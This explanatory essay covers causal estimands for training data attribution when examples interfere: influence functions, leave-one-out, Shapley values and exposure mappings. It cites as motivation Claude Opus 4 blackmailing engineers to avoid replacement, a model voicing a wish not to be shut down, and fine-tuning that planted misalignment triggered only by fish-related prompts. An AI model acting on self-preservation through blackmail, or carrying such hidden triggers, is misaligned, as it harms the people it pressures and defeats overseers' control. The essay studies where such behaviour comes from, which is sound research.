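# Training data attribution when examples interfere with one another in large models

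## What data attribution claims, and how training examples interfere

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on its training examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits every attribution into a behaviour, a training entity that may have contributed to it, and a measure of the entity's influence on it. The entity is usually a single example, such as a web page or a conversation, but it can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole dataset. Developers use attribution to select training data and to find where a model learned a fact. In AI safety, the aim is often to find the data that made a model harmful.

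Most methods score training examples one at a time and add up the scores to estimate the effect of a group. That works if each example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Often, though, an example's effect depends on which other examples are included, which is called interference. Two examples may duplicate each other, one may undo the other, or they may have an effect only together.

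A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen dataset. An example affects the finished model only through the changes it causes in the parameters, and every other example changes the same parameters.

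Attribution claims can also take the form "these documents made the model misaligned", meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it learned that engineers might replace it. Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). Read causally, this means that the model would have blackmailed less if that text had been missing from the training data and all else had stayed the same.

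*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's evidence. The researchers left the old text in place and trained on new documents, some about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude and some telling stories of AIs that behave well. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that documents about AI can change the behaviour, but it doesn't settle how much of the blackmail the old text caused, because the new documents may reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

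Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the claim. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. The 14-point difference can't be attributed to depictions of evil robots alone, because the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI.

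### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

With the examples in question numbered from 1 to $n$ and all other data held fixed, a training set is a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is included and 0 if not. The behaviour score $f(x)$ is the number to be explained, such as the rate of blackmail across a fixed list of test scenarios, measured after training on $x$. Two runs on identical data can give different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are partly random, so $f(x)$ is the average over such runs. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, for example, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models in each of their data-filtering experiments, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data.

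There are $2^n$ possible training sets and so $2^n$ values of $f$, of which a developer usually sees one. Statisticians call such values potential outcomes. In the standard set-up, which Ding (2023) lays out in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, each unit $i$ has an outcome $Y_i(1)$ if it gets the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ if it doesn't. If the unit is a person with a headache and the treatment is aspirin, the causal effect is the difference between the headache with the pill and the headache without it, at the same moment. Nobody can observe both. For training data, the treatment is inclusion, and the effect of example $i$ is

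$$f(1, x_{-i}) - f(0, x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ lists which of the other examples are in the set.

Writing $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Donald Rubin stated in 1980 and which has two parts. One is consistency, which requires that the treatment come in a single version, or in versions that don't change the outcome. "Removing a document" doesn't meet this requirement until we specify what, if anything, replaces the document. Tice and colleagues replaced removed documents with repeats of the ones they had kept. Paulo and colleagues mostly let the dataset shrink, and found almost no difference when they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant. The choice made little difference in their case, but anyone making an attribution claim still has to specify it.

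SUTVA also requires no interference, meaning that one unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment of other units. Ding's example of a violation is the flu shot, because if my friends get vaccinated, my own chance of flu falls whether or not I had the shot.

Joint training breaks the assumption that treating one unit does not affect another unit's outcome. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) examines this for the privacy problem of telling from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. The units are records, and each record's outcome is a score computed from the model, such as how well the model predicts that record. Adding record $j$ to the training set changes the model, which can change the score for record $i$. Since this holds for every pair, every record can interfere with every other. A vaccine researcher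 can limit interference by picking towns that are far apart, but examples in one training run have no such distance between them.

When the subject is a model's behaviour there is a single outcome, $f(x)$, that all the examples share. The no-interference assumption then says that including example $i$ changes the score by the same amount, call it $\tau_i$, whatever $x_{-i}$ is. Start with none of the examples and put in the members of $x$ one by one. Each contributes its own constant, so

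$$f(x) = f(0, \dots, 0) + \sum_i \tau_i x_i.$$

For a shared score, assuming no interference is the same as assuming additivity. Any two examples can interfere because they train the same parameters, but how much they interfere has to be measured.

### The influence function

Retraining a large model once for every example is impractical, so most methods estimate effects from one trained model. The best-known tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes applying it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs studied was a reply in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training passages merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing",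 while for the 52-billion-parameter model they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

The derivation is short. Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on example $j$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and suppose that training on all $n$ examples has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)$. Give example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum the reweighted gradient is zero:

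$$\nabla L(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ shows that the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, called the Hessian. Removing the example altogether means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Now write the behaviour score as a function $\phi(\theta)$ of the parameters. The estimated effect of removing example $i$ from the full training set is

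$$f(0, x_{-i}) - f(1, x_{-i}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The example gradient $\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest. Training on the example discourages the parameters from moving in that direction, and removing it takes away this effect. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ determines how the parameters move as a result. They move further in directions where the average loss is flatter, because the data as a whole constrain them less there. The behaviour gradient $\nabla \phi(\hat\theta)$ then gives the change in the score for a small parameter movement in each direction.

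The rest of the training set enters the formula through $H$ and $\hat\theta$, but both are computed with every example present. For a group of examples, the usual practice replaces the single example gradient with the sum of the group's gradients, so the group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Additivity is convenient because one can compute the scores once and find the top group of any size by sorting, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*.

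The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, and neither condition holds for large models. Practitioners add a damping term to the Hessian or replace it with a better-behaved matrix. Deng and colleagues note that for deep networks the result approximates a somewhat different quantity from the true leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the score after removing one example from the full training set and retraining.

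Additivity can fail even when none of these problems arise. Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on five 0s and five 1s, with half the squared error as the loss on each number. Training sets the parameter to the average, 0.5, and the behaviour score is the parameter itself. For one of the 1s, the example gradient is −0.5 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing it is −0.05. This is close to the actual change of −0.056, since retraining gives 4/9. If all five 1s are removed, the summed estimate is −0.25, but retraining gives 0, a change of −0.5. Using exact leave-one-out effects hardly helps, since five of them add up to only −0.28.

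### Redundancy, complementarity and cancellation

Cinelli and co-authors remark that "each SUTVA violation violates SUTVA in its own way", a line quoted by Even and colleagues. Three patterns cover many of the violations in training data, and two examples, A and B, are enough to show them. The table gives each training set a behaviour score of 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't.

| Training set | Redundancy | Complementarity | Cancellation |
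|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training examples can be redundant. Suppose a training set contains two copies of an article with a false claim, and either copy is enough to make the model repeat the claim. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both stops the model from repeating the claim. If we start with an empty training set and add both copies, their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects, because the second copy adds nothing.

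The literature describes this pattern from both ends, which can confuse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, look at removal and call it amplification. In linear regression they show that removing $c$ identical copies of a data point has an effect

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as large as removing one copy. Here $h$ is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. The ratio always exceeds $c$ when there are at least two copies, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. In the averaging example $h$ is 1/10 and $c$ is 5, so the ratio is 9. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, are concerned with what examples contribute and call the same pattern submodular. They observe that influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so a hundred examples of a common and essential fact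 could all rank below one example of something unique and less important.

Fine-tuning data can be very redundant. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, the rate of misaligned answers stayed close to 45%. Redundancy may also explain why extra documents about misaligned AIs had little effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, and didn't raise it at all on a separate set of questions for which the team had written no matching documents. The web text may already have contained enough similar material.

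Two training examples are **complementary** when neither is enough on its own to produce a behaviour. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) gives a clear case. Some fine-tuning documents described what a fictional chatbot called Pangolin does, such as replying in German. Others stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The test prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", so a model could reply in German only by combining the two kinds of document. With one form of prompt, GPT-3 models did so on most test inputs, though scores across the experiment were low. Leave-one-out effects overstate the combined contribution of complementary examples. If removing either example lowers the score from 1 to 0, the two effects sum to −2, although removing both lowers the score by only 1.

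It is less clear how common this is among separate documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models learned a hidden concept from data points that each only partly identified it. However, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, failed to chain two new facts without writing out its reasoning when the facts came from separate fine-tuning documents, but sometimes succeeded when they appeared in the same document. Both GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B are old and weak by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to how well today's models combine information from separate documents.

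Examples can also be complementary without forming a chain of facts. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues derive that two similar inputs tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because inputs with different labels together locate the boundary between the classes.

**Cancellation.** Example A produces the behaviour and B suppresses it. An additive score can represent opposite effects by giving A a +1 and B a −1, but it can't fit the table, where B has an effect only when A is present. If both are present and A is removed, the score stays at 0, so A appears to have no effect as long as B is there. Hu and colleagues find a stranger version in linear regression, where removing either of two points raises the score, but removing both raises it by less than removing just one.

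Tice and colleagues report results close to this table at pretraining scale. They added synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, making up about 1% of the training text, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% with all the ordinary discussion of AI still in place. Filtering out that discussion as well gave a comparable result. Removing the ordinary discussion therefore lowered the rate by 14 points without the new documents and by little or nothing with them. Part of this difference is a floor effect, since a rate of 9% can't fall by 14 points, but a floor effect is also one way that effects can fail to add up.

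Cancellation also depends on training order. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts from a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Further fine-tuning on about 120 samples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Shuffling the secure samples in among the insecure ones might not have the same effect, but the vector $x$ would be identical, because it records which examples are in the set and not their order.

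Whether training examples cancel depends on the behaviour score $f$. In one experiment, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish. The model looked aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt touched on fish or the sea. The harmless recipes therefore appear to cancel the poisonous ones only when $f$ is measured on the standard questions.

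### Ten examples and a threshold

A slightly larger example will serve from here on. Ten related training examples produce a behaviour if at least six of them are in the training set:

$$f(x) = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + \dots + x_{10} \ge 6, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Real models also have thresholds, though blurrier ones. *Persona Features* fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, whereas with insecure code it took a share of 75%. Since the total stayed fixed, each bad example also displaced a good one, so cancellation may have helped set the threshold. The models were already changing well below it. An internal feature that the paper associates with toxic characters grew more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The parameters can therefore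 change gradually even when $f$ has a threshold.

When all ten examples are present, removing any one doesn't change the behaviour, so all ten leave-one-out effects are zero, and so is their sum. An influence function also gives zero if slightly reducing one example's weight acts like slightly reducing the number of examples, because the score is flat near ten. Removing any four examples also has no effect, but removing any five eliminates the behaviour.

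Now suppose the training set holds only six of the ten. Removing any one of them lowers the score by 1, so the six leave-one-out effects sum to −6, although the score can fall by only 1 in total. The same examples that were redundant when all ten were present are now complementary, because an example changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other nine are present. The effect of example 3 is therefore defined only relative to a particular training set or a rule for averaging over training sets, such as the Shapley value.

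## Choosing the causal quantity behind an attribution claim

Someone who claims that example 3 caused a behaviour may mean that the behaviour would disappear without it, that it makes a difference in a typical training set, or that it deserves some share of the credit. Under interference these are different quantities, with different values in the ten-example threshold case. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity a claim refers to. An analyst should choose the estimand before choosing a method, because a good estimate of one quantity can be badly wrong about another.

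### Effects of one example and effects of a group

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ examples, and write $f(S)$ for the behaviour score when exactly the examples in $S$ are included. If $S$ doesn't contain example $i$, adding it changes the score by the example's marginal contribution,

$$\Delta_i(S) = f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S).$$

A positive value means the example promotes the behaviour. According to *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), the most popular methods for valuing training data use semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions. Semivalues differ in how much weight they give to sets of each size.

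The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the largest set:

$$f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the score with the example minus the score without it, so a positive effect means that removing the example lowers the score. It is the right quantity for deciding whether to delete one document from an otherwise finished dataset.

Alternatively, suppose that each of the other examples gets into the training set with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The expected effect of example $i$ is then

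$$\tau_i(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\Delta_i(S),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of examples in $S$. At $p = 0.5$ every set has the same weight, and the result is the Banzhaf value, which dates from a 1965 analysis of influence in weighted voting. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, of all semivalues, it is the most robust to noise in the measured score. That is a good reason to use it for ranking examples when training runs are noisy, but it has no bearing on whether the claim was about half-sized training sets in the first place. The coefficients of a datamodel, a regression of the score on which examples were included, estimate expected effects of this kind.

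The Shapley value, which also comes from game theory, gives equal weight to every size of set, and splits that weight equally among the sets of each size:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k} \Delta_i(S),$$

where the inner sum covers the sets of size $k$ that lack example $i$. It's easier to picture as a procedure. Put the examples in a random order and add them to an empty set one at a time. The Shapley value of example $i$ is the average change in the score at the moment it goes in. In any one ordering the changes add up to $f(N) - f(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values add up to that too.

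A claim about a group of examples $G$ needs a group effect, the change in the score when the whole group goes in or out together. Removing the group from the full set tests whether it was necessary:

$$f(N) - f(N \setminus G).$$

Adding the group to a base set $B$ that contains none of its members tests whether it was sufficient, given that base:

$$f(B \cup G) - f(B).$$

These tests can disagree completely. When two copies of an article are redundant, either copy is sufficient if added to an empty set, but neither is necessary. Complementary documents are each necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. In the threshold example, removing either examples 1 to 5 or examples 6 to 10 eliminates the behaviour, but neither group produces it when added to an empty set. An investigator who tried removing only examples 1 to 5 might wrongly conclude that those five were the cause.

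With real behaviour scores, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. In the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, discussion of AI was necessary for 14 percentage points of the 45% misalignment rate, but not for the rest. They also tested sufficiency by adding documents about misaligned AIs, but only relative to ordinary web text. The same documents might have had a much larger effect if added to a base set with no similar material.

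### The threshold example in numbers

Adding all ten examples raises $f$ from 0 to 1. Adding a single example changes $f$ only when exactly five of the other nine are present, so its effect under any of these averages is the weight that average gives to that case.

For leave-one-out at the full set, all nine others are present, so the weight is zero. If the others are included at random, the number present follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly five is

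$$\tau_i(p) = \binom{9}{5}p^5(1-p)^4 = 126\,p^5(1-p)^4.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $126/512 \approx 0.246$. At $p = 0.9$ it is $126 \times 0.59049 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0074$, because when each of the other nine examples is very likely to be included, it's rare for only five to be. For the Shapley value, examples are added in random order, and the behaviour appears when the sixth is added. Each of the ten is equally likely to be sixth, so each gets 0.1.

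| Estimand | Effect of one example | Sum over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out at the full set | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect, $p = 0.5$ | 0.246 | 2.46 |
| Expected effect, $p = 0.9$ | 0.0074 | 0.07 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the group effect of 1, but their definition guarantees this for any $f$, so the sum is no reason to treat them as the correct answer. It shows that the whole effect has been divided among the examples, not that a share of 0.1 predicts the effect of removing one example. Removing one example changes the score by 0. Removing four, with shares totaling 0.4, also changes it by 0, and removing five, with shares totaling 0.5, changes it by 1.

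Shapley values don't distinguish two redundant examples from two complementary ones, since each example gets 0.5 in both cases. Yet removing one example has no effect on the behaviour in the redundant pair and destroys it in the complementary pair. The expected effects at $p = 0.5$ are also 0.5 in both cases, but at $p = 0.9$ they are 0.1 for redundant examples and 0.9 for complementary ones.

### Expected effects and the experiment behind them

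The sum of 2.46 looks odd because the score can rise by only 1 in total. It makes more sense when compared with experiments on people, who also interfere with one another. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2019) mentions get-out-the-vote campaigns, where a person may respond to a message that someone else in the household received. Each person $i$ has an outcome $Y_i$ that can depend on everybody's treatment, so the effect of person $i$'s own treatment, $Y_i(1; z_{-i}) - Y_i(0; z_{-i})$, can depend on the others' treatments, $z_{-i}$.

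Averaging over people gives one average effect for every possible assignment of treatments, which is far too many numbers to be useful. So Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens average again, over the random assignments $Z$ that the experiment could have produced, and call the result the expected average treatment effect (EATE):

$$\tau_{\text{EATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(1; Z_{-i}) - Y_i(0; Z_{-i})\,\big].$$

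Without interference, the expected average treatment effect (EATE) equals the ordinary average treatment effect. When all training examples share a single score $f$, every $Y_i$ is $f$, and the EATE is the average of the individual expected effects. In the threshold example, the EATE is 0.246 in an experiment that includes each example with probability 0.5, and about 33 times smaller in one that includes each with probability 0.9. Sävje and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, an estimate from one experimental design is informative about designs close to it, but near a threshold, designs with inclusion probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 are not close.

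According to their paper, standard estimators come near the EATE in large samples even if the experimenter wrongly assumes no interference, as long as the average amount of interference stays limited. A shared behaviour score doesn't satisfy that condition, since one outcome depends on every example. Estimating these effects for $f$ takes many training runs, and single-run experiments have to measure a separate outcome for each example.

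The result of an experiment depends on how examples are sampled together, as well as on each example's probability of inclusion. Suppose each training run includes exactly six of the ten examples, chosen at random. Every run then shows the behaviour, so the average score is the same with and without example 3. Yet in the 60% of runs that include example 3, deleting it would leave five examples and end the behaviour. In the other 40%, adding it would change nothing, because the other nine already supply six. The expected effect of example 3, with the others held fixed, is therefore 0.6, while the difference between the averages is 0.

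The averages miss the effect because in this design leaving out example 3 always means adding another example. Sävje and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, where a difference in averages can appear even when no unit's own treatment affects its outcome, because the others' treatments differ between the two sets of assignments. Including each example independently avoids both problems.

#### Direct and indirect effects

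The EATE covers only the effect of a unit's treatment on that unit's own outcome. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, call this the average direct effect, $\tau_{\text{ADE}}$, and define an average indirect effect for what one unit's treatment does to everybody else:

$$\tau_{\text{AIE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_j(w_i = 1; W_{-i}) - Y_j(w_i = 0; W_{-i})\,\big],$$

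where $W$ is the random assignment and $w_i$ is unit $i$'s own treatment.

The distinction matters for memorisation, where the outcome for each training example is how well the model reproduces it. The usual measure is self-influence, the effect of including an example in training on the model's prediction for that same example. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* points out that other examples, especially near-duplicates, also have a large impact on memorisation.

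Suppose that training on any one of four near-identical passages lets the model recite all four, and that each passage is included independently with probability 0.5. Including a passage changes whether the model can recite it only if the other three are absent, so the direct effect is 1/8. The passage has the same effect on each of the other three, so the indirect effect is 3/8. Measuring only self-influence, which is the direct effect, would miss three quarters of the total.

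*Degree of Interference* (Ohnishi, Karmakar and Sabbaghi, 2023) defines a spillover effect as the effect on a unit of changing all the other units' treatments at once while keeping its own fixed. For a passage left out of the training data, the expected spillover is the chance that at least one of the other three was included, which is 7/8. This number is more useful than either of the others to someone who wants to know whether deleting their text from the training data would protect it.

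Hu, Li and Wager prove that, when units get the treatment independently, the direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes as every unit's probability of treatment increases slightly. In the four-passage example, the chance of recitation is $1 - (1-p)^4$. Its slope is $4(1-p)^3$, which at $p = 0.5$ equals 1/2, the sum of the direct effect (1/8) and the indirect effect (3/8).

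The theorem also accounts for the 2.46. If all ten units share the outcome $f$, the direct and indirect effects together equal the sum of the ten individual effects. That sum is the slope of the curve relating the inclusion probability to the chance of the behaviour:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \tau_i(p) = \frac{d}{dp}\,\Pr(\text{at least six of ten included}).$$

The chance is 0.377 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.633 at $p = 0.6$, a rise of 0.256 for an increase of 0.1 in $p$. The curve climbs from 0 to 1 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1, but it is much steeper in the middle and almost flat at 0.9. The Shapley value turns out to be the average of $\tau_i(p)$ over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1:

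$$\int_0^1 126\,p^5(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{126}{1260} = 0.1.$$

This holds for any $f$, because integrating $p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}$ gives exactly the Shapley weight on the set $S$.

### Comparisons between fixed training sets

An expected effect averages over training sets that nobody may ever use. A comparison between two particular training sets, such as the full set and the full set without a group, doesn't involve any averaging over sets. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, treat these as two classes of estimand and show when they agree. They write a unit's outcome as

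$$Y_i(z, e) = \alpha_i + \beta_i z + B_i(e) + z\,C_i(e),$$

where $z$ is the unit's own treatment and $e$ is its exposure, a summary of what the others received. Choosing that summary is the job of an exposure mapping. The term $B_i(e)$ is what the others do to the unit regardless of its own treatment, and $C_i(e)$ is the interaction between the two. If $C_i$ is zero, the expected direct effect is the same under every way of assigning treatments, and it equals the fixed comparison in which the others receive nothing. If $C_i$ isn't zero, an expected effect includes an average of the interaction and changes whenever that average does.

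In the cancellation case, example B lowers the score by 1 if example A is present and does nothing otherwise. B's expected effect is $-p$, where $p$ is the probability that A is included. A reported effect of −0.5 for B therefore partly reflects how often the experiment included A.

Karwa and colleagues also insist on separating the allocation policy, which is a distribution that forms part of the question, from the distribution used in the experiment that answers it. A filter for harmful documents is a natural example of a policy, because real filters miss some of what they look for. If a filter catches each of the ten threshold examples independently with probability 0.3, the chance of the behaviour falls from 1 to 0.85. With a catch probability of 0.5 it falls to 0.38, and with 0.9 it becomes negligible. None of these results is a leave-one-out effect or a multiple of one.

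The experiment can use different probabilities from the policy, because an analyst can reweight the runs, but a few runs may then dominate the estimate. Suppose the policy uses $p = 0.9$ and the experiment uses $p = 0.5$. All ten examples are present in 35% of runs under the policy but in only one of every 1,024 runs in the experiment, on average, so each such run would need a weight of about 357.

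Fixed comparisons are even harder to estimate. Karwa and colleagues show that, under ordinary randomisation and without further assumptions about the outcomes, the sample size needed can grow exponentially with the number of units that interfere with each one, because the experiment rarely produces the exact combination in question. For expected effects, polynomial growth can be enough if the experiment matches the policy.

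A developer can train on any two training sets, whereas a vaccine trial can't put the same population through the same season twice under different treatments. Measuring the effect of removing a named group therefore takes only two training sets, however many examples the group contains, but measuring the leave-one-out effects of 10,000 individual examples takes 10,001. In either case, each training set may need several runs.

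### The outcome as a distribution

The score $f$ is an average over training runs, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are misaligned on average. Every run could produce a model with a 10% rate, or one run in ten could produce a model that is always misaligned. A change to the data that turned the first situation into the second would not change $f$, but most developers would want to know about it.

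In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose treating the whole distribution as the outcome. They view training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that the dataset determines, and attribution as measuring how that distribution changes when an example is removed. One can measure the change by the difference in means (the quantity discussed so far), the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance picks up changes in both the mean and the variance.

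The choice of causal quantity affects which examples look important. In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, but a different point ranked first by Wasserstein distance. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly and made predictions vary much more between training runs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples that mainly affected the variance, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

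They also compared whole rankings. For each of two small networks, one trained on MNIST and one trained to predict the strength of concrete, they created 20 training sets, each missing a random 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each. They then ranked the removed subsets by change in the mean, change in variance and Wasserstein distance. The top tenth by change in the mean shared 54% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance on MNIST and 47% on the concrete data, but only 11% and 8% with the top tenth by change in variance. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average, so knowing which subsets changed the mean most was almost no help in finding those that changed the variance most.

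#### Noise in leave-one-out effects

Run-to-run variation is also relevant to the old criticism that influence functions' predictions have almost no correlation with the results of actually removing one example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained the concrete network 500 times on the full data and 500 times without each of four examples. They predicted the effect of removal with unrolled differentiation, a relative of influence functions that follows an example's effect through every step of training. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs. They conclude that leave-one-out effects are real but hidden by noise. Four removed examples and one test input are weak evidence for a correlation, but simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

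Suppose that misalignment rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With $m$ runs on each of two training sets, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $5\sqrt{2/m}$ points. Twelve runs per set, the number that Paulo and colleagues used, give a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a group effect of 14 points. If one example changes the rate by 0.1 points, reducing the standard error to half of that takes 20,000 runs per set. So the leave-one-out effect of a single example in a large dataset may be well defined but impractical to measure by retraining.

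#### One particular run

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, mostly doesn't solve the problem, even though it makes training deterministic. Removing one example can shift when every later example appears in training, and small differences can grow until the new run ends up with very different parameters.

One experiment trained ten image classifiers on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to delete. In the first condition, each classifier had its own deletion list, computed from that classifier alone, and was retrained with the same seed. In the second, all ten shared a list based on their average predictions. Both conditions improved average accuracy over training on all the images, and the shared list did better. If influence functions were good at predicting individual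 runs, the individual lists should have done at least as well. However, averaging over ten models also reduces error in the influence scores, which could explain some of the shared list's advantage.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that shifting a trained model's parameters by the influence estimate gives approximately a random draw from the models one would get by training without the example. Their proof needs weaker conditions than the usual derivation of influence functions. Training has to run long enough to settle into a local minimum, but there can be many such minima. This better justifies using influence functions on deep networks, but it doesn't help with interference, because the estimate for a group is still the sum of the estimates for its members.

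A claim about a released model can be a claim about a single training run. It is reasonable to ask whether Claude Opus 4 would have resorted to blackmail if certain texts had been left out of its training data, but retraining experiments measure what the training procedure tends to produce. Drawing a conclusion about the released model requires a further argument, which is harder to make when only some runs produce the behaviour than when nearly all do.

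### A checklist for stating the claim

An attribution claim is definite enough to test once it specifies the five items below. The last column gives an example of each for the claim that internet text portraying AI as evil caused Claude's blackmail. Other defensible choices could lead to different answers.

| Item | What to specify | One version of the blackmail claim |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The score, the prompts used to measure it, and whether the mean, the variance or the whole distribution matters | Mean rate of blackmail on a fixed list of scenarios |
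| Unit | A single document, a cluster of near-duplicates, or everything on a topic | All web documents that portray AI as evil, as one group |
| Baseline training set | What else the model trains on, including later stages of training | Everything used to train Claude Opus 4 |
| Intervention | Removal or addition, and what fills the gap | Removal, with the same amount of unrelated web text in its place |
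| Averaging | Which other examples vary, with what probabilities, and how many runs to average over | No other examples vary; several runs on each training set |

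## Summarising a training set by an exposure mapping

Even a precise claim can be impossible to test by brute force. A typical emergent misalignment dataset has 6,000 examples, which can form $2^{6000}$ different training sets. If the behaviour score could take an unrelated value on each set, we would learn nothing about the others by training on some of them.

Experimenters who study people have the same problem, and they usually deal with it by using an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces the full list of treatments to a few features they assume are the only ones that matter. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (Tiwari and Basu, 2026) gives the example of an experiment that spread information about weather insurance through villages in rural China. The researchers described each villager's situation by the villager's own treatment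 and the share of treated neighbours. For a villager with ten neighbours, this reduces 2,048 possible treatment patterns to 22.

In the ten-example threshold case, the number of examples in the training set is a perfect exposure mapping. It has only 11 possible values, so training on 11 sets, one of each size, would give the score for all 1,024 possible sets.

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, define an exposure mapping as a function $g(x, t_i)$ of the full assignment $x$ and the traits $t_i$ of unit $i$, such as a person's friendships. The value of the function is the unit's exposure. The mapping is properly specified if two assignments that give a unit the same exposure always give it the same outcome:

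$$g(x, t_i) = g(x', t_i) \;\Rightarrow\; Y_i(x) = Y_i(x').$$

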